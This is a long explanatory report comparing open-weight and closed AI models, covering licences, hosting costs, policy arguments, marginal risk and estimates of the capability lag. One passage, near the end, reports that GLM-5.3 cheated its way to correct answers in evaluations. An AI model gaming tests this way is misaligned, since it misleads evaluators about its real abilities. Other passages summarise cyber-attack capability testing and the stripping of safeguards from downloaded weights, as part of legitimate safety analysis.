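| Loss of rights | Apache's patent licence ends if the user sues over patents in the work | No added rule | Meta may end the licence after a breach; it ends automatically if the user sues, claiming that Llama infringes their rights |

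Llama's naming rule also applies to models trained on Llama's outputs, so it covers distillation. Meta's use policy prohibits some uses of Llama 4, such as producing spam or fake reviews. These prohibitions are incompatible with the freedom to use a system for any purpose, even though few people would defend either use.

The user limit goes back to Llama 2, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) repeats it. Fortune (2023) described the limit as a move to lock out rivals. It affects very few companies, partly because Meta counts users in the month before the model's release. Read literally, the clause does not cover a company that reaches 700 million users a year after the release.

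Kimi K2's branding condition is milder, but it is unclear whether even this condition is compatible with the definition of open-source software. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Stef asked an Open Source Initiative mailing list for opinions after people on other forums had argued that it was not.

Moonshot's terms became much stricter with K3. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes a clause about companies that sell access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3, or a model derived from it, commercially. K2's threshold was $20 million a month, and a company above it only had to display a name. The K3 clause counts all revenue, so it covers a large cloud provider even if the provider earns almost nothing from K3. Willison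 notes that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and not "open source", although Yicai Global's headline called it open-source.

Meta has moved in the opposite direction. In August 2026 it released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which Willison considers a step up from the Llama licences. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the British industry group OpenUK, who calls Glimmer's licence "a true open source licence" but says the model isn't fully open source, because Meta released the weights without the training data, code and other components.

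It is also uncertain how well software licences work for weights. *The Model Openness Framework* treats weights as data and recommends licences written for data, because most permissive software licences do not mention data and no court has tested how they apply to it. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright protects weights, and asks only for an explicit statement that they are freely available to all.

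### Are any leading models fully open?

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) assessed sixteen "notable open releases" in August 2026. None came with the data recipe that the Open Source AI Definition requires. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report had a licence the Initiative approves, but cautions that having such a licence does not mean a model meets the AI definition.

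Mozilla's result does not extend to every open model. In the introduction to the same report, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model's weights, data and training code. That description fits Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model from the Swiss AI Initiative. Olmo 3, from the American non-profit Ai2, is similarly well documented. The sixteen releases Mozilla examined cannot have included either model unless Mozilla found fault with their data recipes. The finding is therefore evidence about what prominent developers choose to publish.

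The European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld run, includes both kinds of model. In August 2026 it listed more than 120 models, apparently in order of openness. Apertus was second and Olmo 3 fourth, while Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 were below eightieth.

The table shows what the developers of five models in use in late 2026 have released. All five developers publish evaluation results, and people can run the four open-weight models with freely available software.

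| Model | Weights | Training code | Training data | Intermediate checkpoints | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Apertus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | Yes | No | No | No | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Some infrastructure | No | No | Kimi K3 License |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No | No | No | None for the weights; customers accept OpenAI's terms |

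A company that wants to sell access to a model might prefer Glimmer to K3 because of the licence, even though Moonshot published more of its code. A researcher studying how training data affects a model's behaviour would need Olmo 3 or Apertus.

The fully documented models are also much smaller. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, while K3 has 2.8 trillion. Someone who wants the most capable open-weight model therefore can't get its training data. The Open Source Initiative warns that the original developer's choices then become defaults for everyone who builds on the model. Those choices can spread widely, because about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

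## What access to the weights changes

Most people who download a model never see its training data, but the weights alone give them a good deal of control otherwise held by the developer. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models in 2024. Its *Background* chapter explains that people who can run and modify a model themselves don't have to share their data with the developer, and that the developer can no longer control the model or see what they do with it.

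The table compares downloaded weights with two ways of using a closed model. In the middle column, the customer uploads examples and the developer fine-tunes the model on its own servers, where the new weights stay. "Provider" means the developer or a cloud company that hosts the model for it.

| Who can... | Closed model, API only | Closed model, fine-tuning by its developer | Downloaded weights |
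|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect internal activity | The developer | The developer | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Retrain the model | The developer | The customer, with the methods and data the developer allows | Anyone who can afford the computing |
| Run it privately | Nobody outside the provider | Nobody outside the provider, which also receives the training examples | Anyone with suitable hardware |
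| Keep an old version | The provider decides | The provider decides, even for the customer's own version | Anyone who keeps the files |
| See users' requests | The provider, within its contract | The provider, within its contract | Whoever runs that copy |
| Refuse a customer | The provider | The provider | A hosting company can, but the customer can run a copy elsewhere |
| Correct a fault | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer, though customers' versions may need retraining | Each holder, for their own copy |
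| Withdraw the model | The provider | The provider | Nobody |

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model still depends on the provider. They can keep the training examples but can't take the resulting model to another company, and will usually lose it when the provider retires the original model.

People with the weights can also change a model without new data. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, pruning removes some of the parameters, and merging combines several models into one.

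### What outsiders can check about a closed model

Researchers with API access can send a closed model almost any input and study the output. They can score it on a benchmark, count how often it refuses harmless requests, or ask the same medical question a thousand times and see how often the answer changes.

Without the weights, outsiders can't see how a model arrived at an answer. Harwath and colleagues could measure the vectors inside Gemma 4 12B because Google had published its weights. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could repeat that experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra without the company's help. Outsiders also can't verify the number of parameters, the training compute or whether the training data contained the benchmark questions. Developers describe some of this in documents such as model cards, but readers have to trust those descriptions.

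Outsiders may not even know which model produced an answer, because the provider may pass some requests to a different one, as with the fallbacks in Moonshot AI's tests of Claude Fable 5. The resulting scores reflect the product customers get but are a poor measure of what Fable 5's weights can do. Once a provider retires a version, outsiders also can't rerun their tests on it.

### The cost of running a large model

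Being able to download a model is a long way from being able to run it at home, as 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, points out. Moonshot AI published the weights of that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 5 November 2026. Before any working memory, a model needs

$$\text{memory} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, each, they would take up 5,600 gigabytes. At 4 bits, or half a byte, they need

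$$(2.8 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.5 = 1.4 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 1{,}400\ \text{GB}$$

Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives the actual size as 1,561 GB, the same as for the original K3, because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits. Spheron, which rents out AI chips, compares several machines:

| Machine | Total memory | Left after loading the weights | Measured output |
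|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 chips | 1,536 GB | None (25 GB short) | Will not load |
| 8 B300 chips | 2,304 GB | 743 GB | 2,073 tokens per second, 64 requests at once (K3.1 Pro) |
| 32 H100 chips | 2,560 GB | 999 GB on paper, much less in practice | 14 tokens per second, 4 requests at once (K3) |

The remaining memory has to hold working data for every conversation in progress. The H100 machines have less room for this than their total memory suggests, because each chip needs its own copy of some parts of the model. That leaves only about 3.6 GB per chip for most of the working data. H100s also can't calculate with 4-bit numbers, so the software has to convert the weights to 16 bits for each multiplication. At Spheron's price of $70.40 an hour for all 32 chips, generating 14 tokens per second costs about $1,400 per million tokens.

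The eight B300s are far better value. Thunder Compute found prices from $7.10 to $17.80 per chip-hour in October 2026, so running all eight continuously for a month costs between about $41,000 and $104,000. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median rent for the newest generation of chips at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 in October 2024, although the mix of listings changed in between. One machine may not be enough for production traffic. The deployment recipe for Moonshot AI's K3 in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends several.

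The rent stays the same when nobody is using the model. At the speed Spheron measured, eight B300s could generate about 5.4 billion tokens in a month, at $7.61 per million with the lowest rent. A company that needs 100 million tokens a month would use less than 2% of that capacity and pay about $415 per million. A hosting company can fill the machine with requests from hundreds of customers and divide the rent among them. It also handles breakdowns and software updates.

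For these reasons, most users of large open-weight models rent a hosted copy. Nobody can count the private copies, but hosted traffic is large. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosted models, had open weights.

A customer who rents the model from a host gives up some of the advantages in the table's last column, since the host can see requests, refuse customers and stop offering the model. But if the host raises its prices or drops the model, the customer can look for another company that offers the same weights, or run them on rented chips. The model's licence may limit who can offer it.

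At 4 bits per parameter, a small model such as Gemma 4 12B takes about 6 GB, which fits on many laptops. But smaller models are less capable. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single data-centre chip or graphics card scored 23 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Mozilla's developer survey

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models, and 21% used only closed ones. In Greater China and the rest of East Asia, 89% used open models.

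Developers who used closed models were more likely to have one in production (63%) than those who used open models (51%). Multiplying these figures by the adoption rates gives about 45% of all respondents with a closed model in production and 40% with an open one, which narrows the gap from 12 points to about 5.

Among developers using open models, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance. Fewer (17%) said the models did not perform well enough.

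SlashData thinks the main obstacle is the lack of good tools for hosting and updating open models. Its evidence is that production rates rise from 54% in small businesses to 73% in large enterprises for closed models, but only from 53% to 57% for open models. If money or expertise were the problem, large enterprises should do much better with open models too. Mozilla adds that developers who gave up on open models named operational problems more often than those who stayed, but named cost and compliance no more often.

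This is reasonable evidence, but a large enterprise may also prefer closed models for reasons unrelated to tools. Closed providers usually offer security certifications and promise not to store requests, and big companies often require both. Mozilla also campaigns for open AI, though the survey's finding that open models are behind in production does not help that cause.

### The case for publishing weights

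Published weights let safety researchers change one part of a model and measure the effect, as well as test its answers. Other researchers can check the result years later on the same files. More people can also look for flaws, so somebody should find them sooner. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about unsolved safety problems, but it lists more open research and testing among the opportunities these models offer.

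Privacy matters most to organisations such as hospitals and banks. A closed provider may promise to delete a patient's records after answering, but a hospital that runs its own model doesn't have to send them. The hospital loses this benefit if it rents a hosted copy, so it's mainly available to organisations that can afford the hardware or can manage with a small model.

Part of the argument about competition is that if several companies can host the same model, none of them can charge much more than the others. Companies can also build products without training a model from scratch, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American companies signed a public letter against restrictions on open models that would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The letter came amid speculation that the Trump administration might restrict such models (Chow,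 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The signatories had their own interests. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run the models.

Low prices also make it harder for developers to pay for the next model. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but 4% of the revenue. A developer that publishes weights therefore needs another source of income, such as its own hosted service or another line of business.

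Relying on a single supplier became a more pressing concern in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. A company whose product ran on Fable 5 had to switch models at once, whereas nobody could have remotely turned off downloaded weights running on the company's own servers.

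Open weights can also serve people whom commercial providers ignore. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a mobile signal. A hosted model, however capable, would not work there because it needs a connection.

### The case against

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the model if it later proves dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers cannot recall every copy of an open-weight model or ensure that every copy gets a safety update. Removing the files from Hugging Face would not affect copies that people already have. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central copy to take down.

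The developer can't see how people use a downloaded model. If a customer starts planning a cyberattack with a closed model, the provider may notice and close the account. With open weights, only the person or organization running the copy is in a position to notice, and they may be the attacker. People who download the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into them.

Users also find ways around the safeguards of closed models, so keeping the weights private does not make a model safe. NTIA said in 2024 that it had little technical understanding of how well different safeguards worked, although those of closed models might add significant protection.

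A model's size limits some of the risk. Few individuals own a machine that can run a model like K3.1 Pro, so most users have to go through a data centre, whose operator could in principle refuse them. NTIA similarly says that takedown requests are more likely to work on large models. But renting eight B300s for a day costs as little as $1,400, and a given level of ability tends to require less hardware as smaller models improve.

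Safety work on open-weight models has not kept up with the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, calls the available techniques for reducing their risks immature. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 and proposed four ways of testing for the particular risks of open weights. Only one family had been tested in all four ways, and most had been tested in none. This is a criticism of developers' habits more than of openness, since developers can run such tests before they publish a model.

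Some companies that argue against open weights have a commercial interest in doing so. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Anthropic, which sells only closed models, used to object mainly to intellectual property theft and now gives safety as its main concern. The article also notes that the Chinese developer Z.ai published no safety framework for its open-weight GLM-5.2, so the concern has some basis whatever Anthropic's motives.

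### Marginal risk

Almost any capable model can help somebody do harm, so it isn't enough to show that an open-weight model could. NTIA's report therefore asks about marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing the weights adds to what already exists. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater with published weights than with a comparable closed model.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
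3. It comes from future releases and goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

Suppose a new open-weight model can write convincing scam emails. The first condition fails if closed models write them just as readily, the second if a much smaller model writes them equally well, and the third if last year's open-weight models do. In any of these cases, keeping the new weights private would do little to reduce scams. NTIA applies the same conditions to benefits, so supporters of a release can't count something people can already do with existing models as a benefit.

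The test appeals to people on different sides because it stops governments from treating open models more strictly than equally dangerous closed ones. Most commenters on NTIA's plans supported it, and by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" in its favour. Based on the evidence available in 2024, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them at that time.

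OpenAI also used the idea before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, when it compared them with models that people could already use, including the open-weight DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that this comparison mattered more than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do little after releasing the weights.

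The third condition is weak because the first developer to publish a dangerous model fails the test, while everyone who copies it passes. NTIA anticipated this and said that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines the same problem in companies' safety policies. Developers can compare a new model with a "pre-AI" baseline, meaning the technology people had before modern AI, such as that of 2023, or with a "post-AI" baseline, meaning the riskiest models already available. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean.

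The choice of baseline can make a large difference over time. Suppose there are 20 releases, each of which makes a certain kind of attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before. Every release looks nearly harmless against a post-AI baseline, but by the last one the success rate is 2.65 times the pre-AI baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this a "boiling frog" effect. It also warns that companies may weaken their safeguards because a competitor has done so and they wrongly assume that total risk will stay the same. Accidents such as bad medical advice probably increase with the number of users, so a second careless provider can add harm even if its model is identical to the first one's.

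NTIA conceded that most evidence about risk comes from models already released, so it may arrive too late to inform the decision. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) keeps the marginal-risk test but argues that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm a model will eventually do, because people keep modifying it. It proposes that certain changes should trigger a new evaluation, and calls for the most thorough testing of any open-weight model that surpasses the best closed ones.

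Despite these criticisms, the test can still help a government decide whether withholding one particular model would prevent much harm. But it can't be used to judge whether the total risk from all available models is acceptable. A pre-AI baseline is the better guide for that.

### Releases between the two poles

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that policy should stop treating release as a choice between open and closed. A developer can give vetted researchers the weights and everyone else an API, or widen access in stages as it learns about the risks. A closed product can also be built on published weights, as Composer 2 was.

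Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a restricted release in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

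The same ability can help an attacker break into a system or help its owner repair it first. Anthropic therefore gave organisations that maintain widely used software access to Mythos Preview, so that they could start repairs before others had similar models. The eleven outside launch partners included three big cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the chipmaker Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It wanted to develop better safeguards before offering models of that class to everyone.

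Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the reasoning. The partners' results also support it. By June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was also adding about 150 organisations, which had to meet its security requirements. But a private company was deciding who could protect themselves first, and it might not include the maintainer of a small but important program. Anthropic partly addressed this by donating $4 million to open-source security organisations and letting maintainers apply for access.

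The restriction on this class of model did not last long. In early June Anthropic promised to release Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks (9to5Mac, *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases*, 2026). By October the company had three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks on cyber work for those who qualified.

Anthropic could adjust access in this way because its partners used Mythos through an API and never received the weights. If it had sent the weights to about 50 organisations, one leak would have had the same effect as publishing them. But Anthropic can restrict only its own model. It expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, and the defenders' head start ends when one of them publishes the weights of such a model.

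## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. How long a restricted release like Project Glasswing keeps defenders ahead depends on this lag.

### Measuring the lag

To calculate the lag, one takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first closed model available to the public that scored at least as high, and subtracts the dates:

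$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

Here $D$ is the day the weights appeared and $T$ is the day the closed model came out.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag for major releases since May 2024, using scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Raschka dates the release of the K3.1 Pro weights to 4 November (some reports say the 5th), which makes the lag 64 days. But on 3 December, Raschka put the same model 93 days behind.

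Neither score had changed. The 64 days are the lag at release, which is fixed. The 93 days run from 1 September to the day of the comparison, so they include the 29 days since the weights came out. This running lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops. Kimi K3, for example, was 95 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July. If no other open-weight model had beaten K3 in the next 100 days, the running lag would have climbed to 195 days and then fallen to 64 with K3.1 Pro. The running lag is more useful to a company choosing a model today, while the lag at release is more useful for guessing how soon somebody will match a new closed model.

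The measured lag also depends on whether it is based on a model's launch or the publication of its weights. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it planned to publish the weights. Using the launch date, the lag was only 52 days.

A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index in June. That matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60.

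Another method is to fit a trend line to each group of models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers this method because it shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But the result depends on the type of curve, and a smooth line hides sudden jumps.

### The estimates side by side

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Open-weight models* page lists its estimates of the gap since 2025, including separate ones for cyber skills and for reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human.

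Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and, for December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Source | Measure | Open-weight models | Lag |
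|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Several flagships since 2024 | 2 to 6 months at release |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR task lengths | Trend for open models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | CAISI's tests in several fields | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | CAISI's tests in several fields | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
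| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Open-weight models tested | About 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The 4.4-month lag that Mozilla calculated means that the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model of the time could. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's.

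Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of test, so a figure such as "four months behind" means little unless the test is named. GLM-5.2, whose weights appeared on 16 June, trailed closed models by 3.4 months on Artificial Analysis's index, about four on AISI's short cyber tasks, six on CAISI's overall measure and nearly seven on AISI's long simulated attack. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most.

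It is also hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure has fallen since most of 2025, when it measured 6 to 10 months. But Epoch AI's overall estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 and 64 for the two Kimi models in 2026.

In November, a joint report by two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) said one can no longer assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. The report relies partly on Anthropic's finding, described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. But Epoch AI put the same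 model 6 to 7 months behind. The committees make a stronger case about the level of danger than about the lag. AISI says the gap has "broadly held" since July, while the cyber skills of models anyone can download have improved a great deal.

### Chinese and American open-weight leaders

The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so most of these estimates also compare two countries. Before Kimi K3 came out in July, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

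The leading American open-weight model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323 on Raschka's index. Claude Fable 5 had reached that score 177 days earlier. The lag for K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model, was 93 days, so Ergo was about three months further behind. Ergo's weights had been out for two days by then. Measured at each model's release, the lags were 175 days for Ergo and 64 days for K3.1 Pro, a difference closer to four months.

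Openness itself probably explains little of the gap. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, a Chinese model available only through an API, scored 149.1 in spring 2026, compared with 151.6 for the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and 158.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The margins of error are several points wide, but Qwen clearly trailed GPT-5.5 even though its weights were private. A developer's chips, staff and data presumably matter more than whether it publishes the weights.

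### Where open models match closed ones, and where they don't

Open models do best at building websites. In July, Kimi K3 entered Arena's ranking for this work in first place and led in six of the seven categories. Developers vote in this ranking without knowing which model produced which result. On Terminal-Bench 2.1's command-line tasks, K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. By late October, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, K3.1 Pro had passed it on Artificial Analysis's main index. An open-weight model can therefore be ahead of one leading American developer's models while trailing another's.

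Open-weight models do less well on professional work. Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo rating points on a benchmark of expert office tasks. By the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work in about 63% of direct comparisons. Moonshot also concedes that K3 is less polished in conversation.

The gap is larger on long documents. In a test that hides several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 41%, although DeepSeek's model came out about two months later. This compares only two models, and neither was the newest of its kind by December. Mozilla took most of its comparisons between K3 and closed models from the developers' own tests.

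Tests of long cyberattacks found a similar weakness, and these tests were independent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, about 20 hours' work for an expert. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. K3 also tried to write attacks for 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

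Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes lack the "generalization magic juice" of closed ones. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells only closed models, but AISI's results fit this view. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall because it can't do one particular step, in which case the result wouldn't measure its ability to plan.

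K3.1 Pro did much better in December. On three new and better-defended networks, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, though neither model completed the hardest network.

### What the scores leave out

In CAISI's results, the gap between GLM-5.2 and the two closed models depends heavily on the benchmark. All scores are percentages, and the closed models are from Anthropic and OpenAI.

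| Benchmark | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school maths contest) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

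The maths test is saturated, meaning that nearly every strong model gets almost everything right. It therefore can't show whether one model could solve far harder problems than another. The lag measured on a saturated benchmark also stops growing, however much closed models improve.

Developers can also train for a public benchmark, deliberately or because its questions are in their data. CAISI keeps PortBench private to prevent this, and GLM-5.2 did much worse on it than GPT-5.5. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated software test, contrary to what Z.ai's coding claim would suggest. Training for the tests can't fully explain these results, though, because GLM-5.2 was also far behind on ExploitBench, which is public. Both of these tests require a long series of correct steps, so difficulty probably accounts for part of the gap.

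A model can cheat during the test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 got some answers right by cheating in evaluations by the firm Irregular. If nobody checks how such a model reached its answers, its score will be too high and it will seem to trail closed models by less than it does.

Average scores also hide differences in reliability. K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. How much this matters depends on whether the user can retry and recognise a success. With a 10% chance each time, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and will know when an attempt has worked. A company that runs a tax calculation ten times can't pick out the right answer unless it has some way to recognise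 it.

Some of the testing methods put open models at a disadvantage. AISI did not adjust its setup to suit them, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the closed models with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers may get worse performance than the scores suggest. Open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both solved every time. AISI did not run GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, so the real cost may have been different.

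Unreleased models, on the other hand, probably make the gap between developers larger than the gap between their released models, by an amount outsiders can't measure. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. For example, OpenAI held GPT-4 back for six months, so a rival that matched it four months after release would have been ten months behind OpenAI's researchers. Open developers delay releases too, but apparently for less time. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai held back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks.

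### Different tests for different periods

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that no single set of benchmarks can track the gap over several years. People design a benchmark to separate the models of their time, developers improve their models until most do well on it, and people then switch to new benchmarks. yaroslavvb's analysis applies 2026 tests to every model, and the 2023 models all score so low that their order is largely noise.

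In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the history into three eras: early scaling from 2022 to 2024, then reasoning models, then agents. They tested the leading open and closed models of each era on benchmarks popular at the time. For the first era, these included school word problems and short programming exercises. Meta's Llama 2 was the open model that approached the frontier in that era.

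They found that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer makes an advance and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. In each era, open models matched the era's first closed model in half the time it had taken in the previous era.

The argument about benchmarks is convincing, but the halving rests on only three eras, which allow just two comparisons. Cloutier and colleagues admit that choosing the models is subjective. Drawing the boundaries between eras in hindsight can also affect the result. The finding covers only how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era. By then, closed developers may have released several better models, so the catch-up time can halve without the lag behind the current leader shrinking.

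### Why the lag is short, and why it persists

A developer that trails the leader can skip most of the leader's failed experiments. It knows that a result is possible, and it can often learn how to achieve it from technical reports, the leader's former employees or the product itself. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed reports, so open developers also learn from one another.

Matching an earlier result takes less compute than reaching it first. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch calls its GPT-5 compute figure speculative, but even if it is three times too high, K2.5 took much less compute to train.

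Open-weight developers have done some of their catching up without training a new base model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. Similarly, K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training.

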